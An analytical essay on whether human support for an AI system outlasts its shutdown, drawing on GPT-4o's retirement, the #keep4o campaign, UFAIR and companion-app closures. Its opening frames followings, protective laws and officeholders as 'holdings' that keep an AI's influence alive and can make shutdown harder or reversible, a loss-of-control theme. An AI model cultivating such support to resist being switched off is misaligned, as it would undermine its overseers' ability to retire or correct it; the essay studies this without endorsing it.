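# Human support for an AI that outlasts the AI

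## What it means for support to outlast an AI

An AI system can gain human supporters, including users who have grown attached to it and groups that campaign on its behalf. In principle, a legislature could also pass a law protecting it, or an official could take office with a duty to look after it. When the company running the system switches it off, some of this support ends and some continues. The more support remains and the longer it lasts, the more influence the AI still has on people after it is switched off.

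In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew one of its ChatGPT models, GPT-4o, from most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reproduces a post on X in which one of them wrote, "I lost Solace today." Solace was evidently the user's name for a companion that ran on GPT-4o, and the user wanted to talk to it again. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) describes how Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) in December 2024 after conversations with a GPT-4o character he called Maya. UFAIR, a nonprofit corporation in Houston, campaigns against the deletion of Maya and other named AIs. As a corporation, it can hold a bank account, hire a lawyer and keep issuing press releases whether or not anyone can still talk to Maya. A Stanford directory entry, CodeX TechIndex's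 *United Foundation for AI Rights*, still listed it as "Active" in August 2026, six months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely, though this is weak evidence that anyone is still working there.

A *holding* is something outside an AI system that works in its favour, whether or not the AI sought it. The holding here is people's support. A *following* is all the people who support a particular AI at a given time, organised or not. *Contact-dependent* support declines once people can no longer interact with the system. *Self-sustaining* support keeps its size or grows through human activity alone after the system is gone. The support of the user who missed Solace looks contact-dependent, while UFAIR at least has the means to maintain the self-sustaining kind. Most followings will include both kinds, and a person can move from one to the other, for instance by joining a campaign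 out of grief and staying for the friends made there.

### Five forms of support

The simplest form of support is an individual's attachment to an AI. Lai studied 1,482 posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o over nine days of August 2025. About 27% expressed a bond with the model as a companion, about 13% described work that had come to rely on it, and 6% did both. Talking with the model sustains both the bond and the reliance. People differ over what they are attached to. One user in Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) insisted that his companion Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Others think of the companion as a *persona*, a named character that a model plays across conversations and that users may try to recreate on another model. Lai describes an earlier study by Banks of people who lost their companions when the app Soulmate closed. Some tried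 to "reincarnate" the companion on a different service, while others grieved as they would over a death. Switching off a model ends the conversation, but the attachment may continue, depending partly on what the user believes is gone.

A community depends on conversation among its members and needs little formal organization. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) describes the movement campaigning for GPT-4o as a global coalition of users and developers, and gives a Gmail address for contact. Members can keep talking after nobody has new exchanges with the AI to report, because they also talk about one another and about the company. A complaint about how OpenAI treats its customers can continue without GPT-4o in a way that missing Solace cannot. In Clubic's summary of Lai's results, posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" contained twice as many claims about rights, consent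 and autonomy, though Lai treats this as an association and not as proof of cause.

Money and staff sustain an advocacy organisation. The Cyan Society in Sacramento, which promotes legal personhood for AI, has US charitable tax status and a donations page. Its cause is AI in general, so it would still have a purpose if any one model were withdrawn. UFAIR is more closely tied to particular models. Al-Sibai's *New Group Claims AI May Be Aware and Suffering* described it as three humans and seven AIs, with all seven AIs running on GPT-4o. But UFAIR's *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025) also spoke up for Sana, a character on Google's Gemini, and Ani, a character from xAI. Such an organisation can survive its members' loss of enthusiasm as long as somebody pays the bills, but without funding it can fold even if it has thousands of sympathisers.

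UFAIR's petition suggests what a law to protect AIs might require: review by a panel before any company resets or deactivates a named AI, and a public registry of AIs that have taken part in published advocacy. If a legislature enacted these measures, they would bind people who had never heard of Maya and remain law after all her admirers had lost interest, but they would do little unless officials and courts applied them. A law can also create beneficiaries and officials who then defend it, a process political scientists call *policy feedback*.

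The last form is the officeholder, whose support rests on a term of office. A commissioner with a mandate to protect an AI system keeps the post's powers until the term runs out or somebody ends it early, whatever happens to the system. The officeholder here is a human, unlike Diella, the chatbot that Albania made a minister, at least on paper, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions. Clear examples of a law or an office created for one particular AI are hard to find, so evidence about these two forms has to come mostly from laws and offices created for other causes.

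An AI's effects can outlast it even when nobody supports it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses that name for what remains in institutions after they withdraw an AI system: altered workflows, contaminated records, lost skills and damaged trust. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to pick out suspect claims for childcare benefit. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, well after the algorithm had stopped running. The algorithm's effects persisted for years, although it had no following. Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker, and he concedes that any lasting influence on Amazon's recruiters is inference. One cause of debris that he lists, path dependency, is also relevant to support. Staff arrange their work around an AI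 until going back is difficult. They may well want the AI returned, even if none of them feels any affection for it.

### What "shutting down" can mean

A *model* is the trained program that turns a user's request into a reply. It consists largely of *weights*, a very large collection of learned numbers stored in files, and whoever has the files and enough computing power can run the model again. Most people meet a model inside an app such as ChatGPT. Software developers reach it through an *API*, an interface through which their own programs send the model requests and receive its answers. A company that "shuts down" a model may therefore be taking any of four steps:

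1. It removes the model from the consumer app. Ordinary users lose it, while developers, and the customers of whatever they have built, keep it.
2. It removes the model from the API. People outside the company can then no longer reach it, unless they have the weights.
3. It stores the weights and does not use them. Nobody talks to the model, but the company could bring it back.
4. It deletes the weights. If no copy exists elsewhere, the model itself is gone and supporters can only imitate it.

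GPT-4o shows how far apart these steps can be. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but change nothing in the API for the time being. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a long-standing campaigner still holding a live video conversation with it in October. Digital Matters, a trade blog, reports in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that the model will be removed from the API on 14 January 2027. Even the first step can affect users unevenly. The user who lost Solace blamed the loss on a team account that had no access to GPT-4o, at a time when OpenAI was restoring the model to other paying customers.

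The statement, made in the autumn of 2026, that GPT-4o's following survived its shutdown can only refer to the model's removal from the app. Some of the people counted as carrying on without the model were still talking to it. Such a claim needs to specify which step of the model's retirement it covers, because it may be true of one step and false of the next. Supporters also distinguish between these steps. The petition *Save GPT-4o* asks for API access that individuals can afford, a "Legacy Interface" for people who cannot write code, and, separately, that OpenAI not delete the model. It cites a commitment by Anthropic, a rival developer, to preserve the weights of its own models.

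Whether a model is stored or deleted matters even to people who cannot use it either way, because supporters can only campaign for its release or preservation while its weights still exist. ITHome reports that in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation called on OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights or, if it had not decided to do so, at least to promise not to delete them.

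### Three questions and a test

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the support persists, whether it still serves the AI's aims, and whether it can restore the AI.

Persistence can be measured by counting people, money, laws and posts some time after the shutdown. It is harder to tell whether the support still serves the AI's aims. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and re-set them as things change. An AI that nobody is running can do none of this. Its supporters may keep pursuing an aim it had, or one they attribute to it, but it can no longer correct them. The group may then undergo *goal drift*, a change of aims after its founder, leader or original purpose is gone. It is not obvious that GPT-4o had any aim beyond answering the person in the conversation. If it didn't, one can only ask whether the campaign's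 demands are still about GPT-4o.

Even if the answer here is no, the support can still do harm. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining that control. A law that restricted what a government could do on behalf of a deleted system would be an example.

Restoring a model requires its weights, computing power and somebody willing to run it. One engineer with the files could do it without any public support, and no amount of support would be enough if every copy of the weights had been deleted. Protests do not always have to last long, either. In August 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying subscribers after five days, by Clubic's count.

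To find out what a shutdown did to a following, the natural comparison is between its size before and its size after. That comparison misleads, because the following would have changed anyway. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, the vast majority of use had already moved to a newer model. The proper test is counterfactual: compare the support some months after removal with what it would have been at the same date had the AI stayed available. In symbols,

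$$\Delta(t) = F_{\text{off}}(t) - F_{\text{on}}(t)$$

where $F_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the size of the following $t$ months after removal and $F_{\text{on}}(t)$ is its size at that date in the world where nobody removed the AI. Suppose an AI has 10,000 active supporters on the day it goes and 4,000 six months later. If boredom and newer models would have cut the number to 3,000 in any case, the shutdown added 1,000 supporters. If 9,000 would have remained, it cost 5,000. The observed figures are identical in the two cases.

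A shutdown can reduce support without ending it, so the sign of $\Delta$ alone does not show whether support lasts. For example, a following that would have doubled had the AI stayed might instead hold steady at 10,000 after the shutdown, and it would still count as self-sustaining. Support is *revocable by shutdown* only if the shutdown causes it to end within a stated time. The length of that time matters because a count taken in the first weeks mostly measures protest against the shutdown.

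Nobody can observe $F_{\text{on}}$ directly. People who kept their access are probably not a fair comparison group, because those who take the trouble to reach an old model through an API are likely to be its most devoted users. $F_{\text{off}}$ is also hard to count. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so counting posts would have made the movement look much larger than it was. The right unit also depends on the form of support. It might be members for a community, income for an organisation, and enforcement actions for a law.

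Human support can outlast an AI without the AI having intended it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that AI-driven processes can persist through ordinary design and organisational choices, and through institutions' dependence on them, without any desire for self-preservation. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed time to move their work and liked the model's conversational style and warmth. UFAIR does claim that AIs asked for its creation, which Al-Sibai reports with open disbelief. But UFAIR's charter and donors, if it has them, would last equally long whether or not the claim is true.

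Nobody seems to have treated this question as a single topic, so the main positions on it are partly reconstructed from neighbouring debates. One view is that support for an AI is mostly attachment to something people talk to, and that it fades when the talking stops. A second is that switching an AI off strengthens its following by giving supporters a loss and a grievance. A third is that organisations and causes may survive the AI but come to serve the people who run them, so that what is left belongs to those people and not to the AI. A fourth is that dependence and law can rule out a shutdown before anyone attempts one.

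## The view that support fades when contact ends

Someone who gets something from talking to a chatbot every evening has a good reason to want it to stay. On one view, an AI's supporters have almost no other reason to support it. If the AI is switched off, they will be upset for a while, then find other company, and within months few of them will still give time or money on its behalf. This view is a reconstruction from studies of how people become attached to chatbots, and the closures of companion apps test only parts of it.

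### How contact builds attachment

Much of the research concerns Replika, an app in which users create a companion and chat with it. For *My chatbot companion* (2021), Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had become friends with theirs. The friendships began out of curiosity and were shallow at first. As users came to trust the chatbot, they told it more about themselves and felt closer to it, helped by its seeming accepting and nonjudgmental. This roughly fits social penetration theory, which says that human friends grow close by telling each other more, and more private, things, as long as the rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

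People in an established friendship may misremember how it started. Skjuve and colleagues also followed 25 new users for 12 weeks, in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). The bond again formed gradually, though users varied considerably in when they began to confide. They grew more attached when they could do many different things with Replika and when it met a deeper need for social contact or self-reflection. Unpredictable behaviour and technical faults could hinder or end the relationship. Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human – Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), adds a questionnaire study of 28 new users, some of whom found even talk about their daily activities intimate. Everyday conversation may therefore be enough to renew the bond, without confessions.

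A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that exposure itself contributes to people's attachment to an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Over a month, that sadness rose by 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions of the model, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones, even though the quality of the relationship declined.

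A small model makes the view's prediction explicit. Let $A$ be the strength of a user's attachment, $c$ the number of conversations a week, $g$ the amount each conversation adds, and $\delta$ the rate at which attachment wears off. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,c - \delta A$$

With steady contact, attachment settles at $gc/\delta$, the level at which each week's contact adds as much attachment as is lost that week. After a shutdown, $c$ is zero and attachment falls from its starting level $A_0$ as $A(t) = A_0 e^{-\delta t}$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 a week, half the attachment is gone in seven weeks and less than 1% is left after a year, but if $\delta$ is 0.01, nearly 60% is left after a year. The view depends on $\delta$ being large. None of these studies measured $\delta$, because all their participants could still talk to the chatbot.

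One finding from the first set of interviews fits the model badly. In the model, halving the contact eventually halves the attachment, but once a relationship had settled, users might talk to Replika less often and still value it. Perhaps an old bond depends partly on memory, as it does between friends who rarely meet. Or perhaps users valued knowing they could open the app whenever they liked, in which case a shutdown takes that away too.

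### People who stop by choice

Some users cut off contact themselves. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, includes several who broke up with a companion and then went back. One could not stay away for more than a few days and compared it to taking drugs. Another returned after about a year because of loneliness, and thought a busier social life or a human partner would have reduced the need.

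The person who came back after a year describes a need for company, which many apps can provide. That kind of loneliness will bring someone back to a service that still exists, but it gives them much less reason to campaign for one that has closed. The return, though it looks like loyalty, is therefore weak evidence against the view that support fades when contact ends.

Many users also drift away from chatbots that are still running. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, of whom 439 answered again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (about a quarter) no longer used chatbots at all. The true share may be higher, since people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer a second survey. So an AI that loses a quarter of its active followers in the year after its shutdown may have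 lost no more than it would have without the shutdown.

### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, a companion app with thousands of users, shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks, who teaches at Syracuse University and studies relationships between people and machines, surveyed 60 of the people affected. According to the university, a few were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. Many described the shutdown as what Banks called "an actual or metaphorical person-loss", and for some that person was a close friend or the love of their life.

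Lai, summarising the study, writes that users talked about the closure variously as deletion, departure and death. How they coped depended on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, a body of data, a platform or just a function. Lai does not say how many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Futurism describes one man who did so with answers he had collected from his companion before the closure, and a woman who instead held a farewell ritual after her companion told her not to copy it.

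Support could fade under each of these interpretations. A user who thinks a product has gone off the market will look for another. One who feels left, or bereaved, may grieve for a long time without demanding anything of anyone. But the survey covered only 60 people out of thousands, so it can show the range of reactions but not how common each one was or how long it lasted. The view is also complicated by the fact that contact with fellow users can replace contact with the AI when it ends. The survey found that many of those affected went to online forums, where they talked to other people who had had AI companions and supported one another.

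The way Soulmate acquired its users is better evidence for the view. Some had come from Replika after it stopped allowing sexual conversations. Futurism reports that when Replika allowed them again, some of these people stayed with Soulmate. Within months, people who had been attached enough to Replika to leave in protest had become attached to Soulmate instead. It would be useful to know how many people did this.

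Support may depend as much on hope of getting the AI back as on contact with it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit communities devoted to relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500 posts, one in ten was about the ending or disruption of such a relationship. Users who thought a change could be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure. If that is right, support will start to fade when people give up on getting the AI back, which may be well after their last conversation with it. A company that stores a model's weights and says so might then sustain support that would have faded if it had deleted them. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from people who were still posting and misses those who quietly moved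 on.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let users go back to the earlier version, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

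In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February of that year and compared those written before the removal with those written after it.

| Posts in Replika communities | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
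| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts stayed high almost every day until the end of February. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the increase. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad. In 40 of them, the writer was mourning what felt like the total loss of the companion.

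Interest in Replika quadrupled when users lost part of what they valued, but these numbers are weak evidence against the view because contact had not ended. Users could still talk to their companions, and finding them cold every day may well have angered them more than silence would have. The data also stop more than three weeks before Luka restored the feature, so they don't show how long the anger lasted or whether the people who wrote those posts kept using the app. The jump in talk of refunds suggests that some were ready to leave.

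*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the removal at Replika set off stronger reactions of loss than OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 by GPT-5. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its former self. They wanted the contact back, and a company can satisfy that wish by restoring it. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 320 users of various companion apps, who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and rated how much they would mourn on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 51 when the old version was gone for good and 39 when they could return to it, compared with 8 for people whose companion had not changed and who were offered no such option. The offer removed some of the grief but far from all of it, at least in an imagined scenario.

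The same researchers asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things they loved ceased to exist. Expected mourning for the companion averaged 64 out of 100, higher than for a favourite car, app or brand but lower than for a pet (75). The comparison with pets helps show that strong attachment can go together with short-lived support, since people can grieve for a dog for years and most of them do not found an organisation.

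### Beliefs that outlast the conversation

The main objection to this view is that a conversation can leave a user with new beliefs as well as a bond. A user may become convinced that AIs deserve protection, or that the company behind this one treats people badly, and may still think so long after the last exchange. If such beliefs last, part of an AI's support doesn't depend on continued contact. There is now some experimental evidence on how long beliefs produced by an AI last.

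In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy question by text with a persuader, without telling them whether it was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

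In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations (nearer ten for most participants), the researchers had 2,782 of the participants rate the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining advantage over humans was 1.5 points. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, which leaves more room for choices made after seeing the data, but they analysed it with the models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

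Earlier follow-ups of persuasion by chatbots had stopped at one and two months. The two-month result comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Together, the two studies are strong evidence against the view that all of a chatbot's effects end with the conversation.

About 86% of the AI's effect had gone by the follow-up. If the effect was shrinking at a constant rate, it was halving roughly every three and a half months, and another ten months would bring it down to about 0.3 points. It may also have fallen quickly to around 2 points and then stayed there. A single follow-up can't distinguish these two possibilities, so it can't show whether the remaining support would last. A third survey at 20 months would help to settle this.

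The experiment also differs from life with a companion in ways that could make it understate or overstate how long support lasts. Participants had short conversations with an unfamiliar AI, often only one on a given policy, whereas a devoted user may have had hundreds with the same character. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. On the other hand, the opinions were about British policy, not AI. Nobody in the study became a supporter of the system that had persuaded them, and most could not have said which system it was.

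### Opinions and actions

Defenders of the view can accept all this and reply that people can hold an opinion without acting on it. A person may still think it was wrong to delete a chatbot but never again do anything about it, and campaigns need people who will join or give money.

Another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seems to support this view. People talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When participants received a new £1 and made the choice again about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either. A smaller effect on what people thought, by contrast, was still detectable after about twice as long.

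But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the donation result is compatible both with actions fading faster than opinions and with the two fading at the same speed. At the second donation, the gap between AI and canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If the original gap of 14.7 pence had shrunk in the same proportion as the AI's effect on attitudes, about 2 pence would have been left, which is well inside that interval. A better argument for the reply is that acting takes effort or money each time and usually needs somebody to organise it, while keeping an opinion takes neither. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

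The reply is limited because opinion alone is sometimes enough. A 2-point shift among millions of former users might influence a legislator who reads polls, even if none of those users ever donates. The view that support fades could therefore be right for a campaign funded by donations but wrong for a bill that needs only passive approval.

### What would settle it

To separate lasting opinion from lasting support, researchers would have to measure both in the same people after an AI had gone. They could ask former users whether the company should bring the AI back, then give them each a small sum to keep or donate to a campaign for its return. They would need to repeat this at least three times over a year or two, and ask the same questions of users of a similar AI that was still running. If the view is right in its simple form, both measures should fall towards the level of people who never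 used the AI. If opinions last but donations collapse, the reply is correct. If both last, the view is wrong. The survey should also ask who has started using another chatbot, because some people who stop supporting the old one may have replaced it, while others may have stopped caring. Sixty respondents would be too few, since even with 2,782, Hackenburg and colleagues could only just tell their remaining effect from zero.

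Companies and governments sometimes create a rough equivalent of an experiment that would be unethical to run, in which people lose their AI companions at random. Sixth Tone reports that two large chatbot apps dropped their companion features on 15 July 2026, when new Chinese rules on services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect. Alibaba's Qwen did so immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before permanent deletion on 15 October. A survey of both groups next year could show whether support differs after a sudden ending and a gradual one, though the two groups may have differed to begin with.

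Replika's cut-off date offers a cleaner comparison. Someone who joined on 31 January 2023 could have the old companion back, while someone who joined on 1 February could not, and there is little reason to think the two differed in other ways. Luka's records of who was still using the app a year later would show whether the restoration kept people using it, but only for newcomers, because everyone near the cut-off had known their companion for just a few days when the feature disappeared. The view is mainly about the attachment of long-standing users, who were all given the choice and so have no comparison group.

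## The view that switching an AI off strengthens its following

Shutting down a chatbot can turn its scattered users into a movement, which may last longer than their interest in the chatbot would have. People who tire of a chatbot leave one at a time and rarely meet, but when a company removes it, everyone still using it loses it on the same day and has a grievance in common. The #keep4o movement made a similar claim about itself in a press release of 10 February 2026, calling its campaign a "predictable explosion of resistance" to OpenAI's removal of user choice. The fuller argument is reconstructed from psychology, economics and research on the GPT-4o protests.

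### How separate users become a movement

Retiring a model can bereave thousands of strangers at once, which a human death seldom does. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that retirement ends every user's relationship at the same moment, with no illness or gradual loss of contact beforehand. Users who grieve for a model can't expect much sympathy from family or colleagues, so they have a reason to look for others who lost the same one, and a hashtag makes those people easy to find. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts made on X between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages.

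Users also blame the company. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many people think of their companion as separate from the platform it runs on. When the companion changes, they see the company as attacking someone who is still in there. One user wrote of watching "as they tear my companion apart piece by piece". In August 2025, users directed much of their anger at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 were to him and 60 were to the company's own account, while no other account received more than 20.

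OpenAI and its staff made this easier. Wu notes that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. In November, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". According to the #keep4o movement, another employee invited people to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on the day of the retirement. By then the movement had collected more than 1,070 testimonials and surveyed 604 users. The survey's claims about clinical benefits deserve little weight because enthusiasts ran it and probably answered it too, but it shows that strangers had organised well enough to run a survey.

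In the last step, people shift from talking about grief to talking about rights, which can help the movement recruit more widely. Someone who misses a companion can ask outsiders only for sympathy, but outsiders may share the complaint that a company withdrew a paid service without asking, even if they find the idea of an AI companion absurd.

There is some evidence of such a change. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the August removal. Of the Japanese posts, 78% were about attachment and 1% criticized how the company ran its platform. For the English posts, the figures were 38% and 8%. Over the following eight months, the demands were more political. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. About a third of the posts that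 cited users' rights as a reason for keeping the model gave no other reason, so some people seem to have objected without being attached to it.

The two sets of figures are hard to compare because Naito coded topics and Wu coded demands. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to label the posts, and has so far published only preliminary checks of its labels against a human reader's. Above all, neither researcher followed individuals over time, so it is unclear whether grieving users became campaigners or stopped posting and left the hashtag to people who had cared about rights from the start.

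### Reactance, exit and voice

*Psychological reactance* is the motivation people feel to regain a freedom they thought they had when somebody takes it away or threatens to. According to the theory, which Jack Brehm set out in 1966, the forbidden option also becomes more attractive, and people may turn hostile to whoever forbade it. ChatGPT's paying users had been free to choose a model from a menu. Someone who had used GPT-4o for a year without thinking much about it might start to value it highly on the day it disappeared from the menu. Reactance could thus create support that did not exist before the shutdown, whereas a shared date and a culprit mostly help existing supporters act together.

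But reactance seems to depend on people thinking they might avoid the restriction. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports two studies of how people respond to restrictions on their freedom, such as lower speed limits in cities. Participants who believed that a restriction was sure to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and valued the lost freedom less. When the researchers presented the same restriction as less than certain, participants viewed it less favourably and valued the freedom more. Laurin explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that it is pointless to fight something you can't change, but that if you might win, it makes sense to want it even more.

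People are unlikely to talk themselves out of missing a companion as readily as they accept a speed limit. But if the finding applies even partly, removing an AI should strengthen its following only while users think the company might bring it back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025, so users who lost it again in February had good reason to hope it would return. The prediction fits Poonsiriwong and colleagues' finding that users who think a change is reversible keep trying to undo it.

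Hope explains why people might fight, but they could also just leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to a decline in quality *voice* and *exit*. Customers whose baker starts selling bad bread mostly go to another baker, and only if there is no other are they likely to complain at length. Suppose that GPT-4o is worth $V$ to a user and the best substitute is worth $S$, after allowing for the trouble of switching. If protesting raises the chance of getting GPT-4o back by $p$ and costs the user $c$ in time and effort, it is worth doing when

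$$p\,(V - S) > c$$

A close substitute makes $V - S$ small, so even a user who loved the old model has little reason to protest. Without a close substitute, the gap is large. Because $p$ is tiny for any one user, this calculation explains protest that takes little effort, such as adding a hashtag to a post, better than it explains months of campaigning. People who campaign for months probably have other motives, including anger and the company of fellow campaigners.

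Lai argues that many GPT-4o users could hardly imagine leaving ChatGPT, because they needed it for work or study and thought of their companion as bound to GPT-4o. To them, switching to a rival service would have meant starting again with a different companion. In Wu's data, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative, while only 2.3% of all posts with usable content were mainly about alternatives or how to switch.

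The second of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who leave stop posting. A hashtag called #keep4o would contain few of them even if most users had switched happily. Some users did switch. One person quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had begun a relationship with a companion on GPT and said "now he's running in Kindroid", another service.

It is also unclear whether the substitutes were much worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the backlash as grief over a broken attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But protest depends on how good users think the substitute is. A user who finds GPT-5 cold will act as if there is no alternative, whatever a careful comparison would show. That impression can improve as people get used to the new model, in which case $S$ would rise and voice would weaken without the company doing anything.

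### What Lai's study measured

Lai's study of English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025 is the best evidence linking lost choice to talk of rights. Lai suspected that the loss of choice turned private complaints into claims about rights. Attachment to GPT-4o and reliance on it for work do not by themselves explain why people protested together.

To test this, Lai scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. Posts with no such language scored 0, phrases like "suddenly changed" scored 1, explicit statements such as "can't choose" scored 2, and words of coercion such as "forced" or "dictated" scored 3. A program searched each post for listed phrases and gave it the highest score among those it found. Two more lists covered rights language ("consent", "democracy") and relational language ("grief", "soul").

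| Language about lost choice | Posts | Also used rights language | Also used relational language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or implicit (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai also compared posts above and below two cut-offs. Among posts that scored at least 1, 27.7% used rights language, compared with 14.9% of posts that scored 0, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). With the cut-off at 2, the figures were 30.6% and 14.9%, a ratio of 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). For relational language, the ratios were 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) and 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), so the data are compatible with no difference. People who wrote about losing their choice were more likely to write about rights but not clearly more likely to write about grief, as one would expect from reactance.

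The table shows that this finding is based on few posts. The doubling is for the two upper levels combined, though Clubic attributed it to words like "forced". All of the increase comes from the coercive level, where the rate more than tripled. Stating plainly that one could not choose made no difference. At the coercive level, 16 of the 31 posts used rights language, about 11 more than the base rate would predict. Those 31 posts may also come from very few people, since the ten most active of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the sample. Lai calls the apparent threshold suggestive.

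The word lists also overlap. Lai describes them as mutually exclusive, but "removed without consent" is an example of coercive language and "consent" is an example of rights language. Unless the program guarded against this, it would have counted a post with the longer phrase as both, and a handful of such posts would account for much of the excess.

The lists also missed most of the posts about lost choice. Two people labelled every post by hand, and Lai reports that the program found only about a tenth of the posts in which they saw some loss of choice. The accuracy figures imply that they saw it in roughly 670 posts, while the program flagged 83. The comparison group therefore included many people who complained about lost choice in words that weren't on the lists, and the true association could be stronger or weaker than the published one. If nearly half the posts touched on lost choice,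 the theme was also much more common in those first days than the small groups in the table suggest.

Lai states that the study is observational, covers nine days on one platform in one language, and draws on posts written for an audience. The #keep4o movement's press release nonetheless cites it as proof that violating a user's agency doubles the chance that the user will join the resistance. But everyone in the sample had already used the hashtag, so the data can show how people framed their protest but not who joins or why.

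They also cannot show that the following grew. That would require a count of supporters, including the quiet ones, and an estimate of how many there would have been if GPT-4o had stayed. Lai's 381 accounts and Wu's 6,270 are not comparable, because Lai covered nine days of English posts and Wu covered eight months of posts in every language. A rough calculation suggests that the active movement was a small part of the following. By the movement's account, OpenAI justified the February retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. The movement mentions roughly 800 million users, so 0.1% would be 800,000 people, and Wu's accounts would be less than 1% of that number. The removal may have made a small minority much more vocal while most of the other supporters moved on.

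### Whether notice or an alternative weakens the effect

If people protest because a loss is abrupt and imposed, a company should be able to avoid a movement by giving warning. Naito recommends gradual rollouts, clearly announced schedules and short periods in which both models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Neither tested these measures, because the change they studied included none of them.

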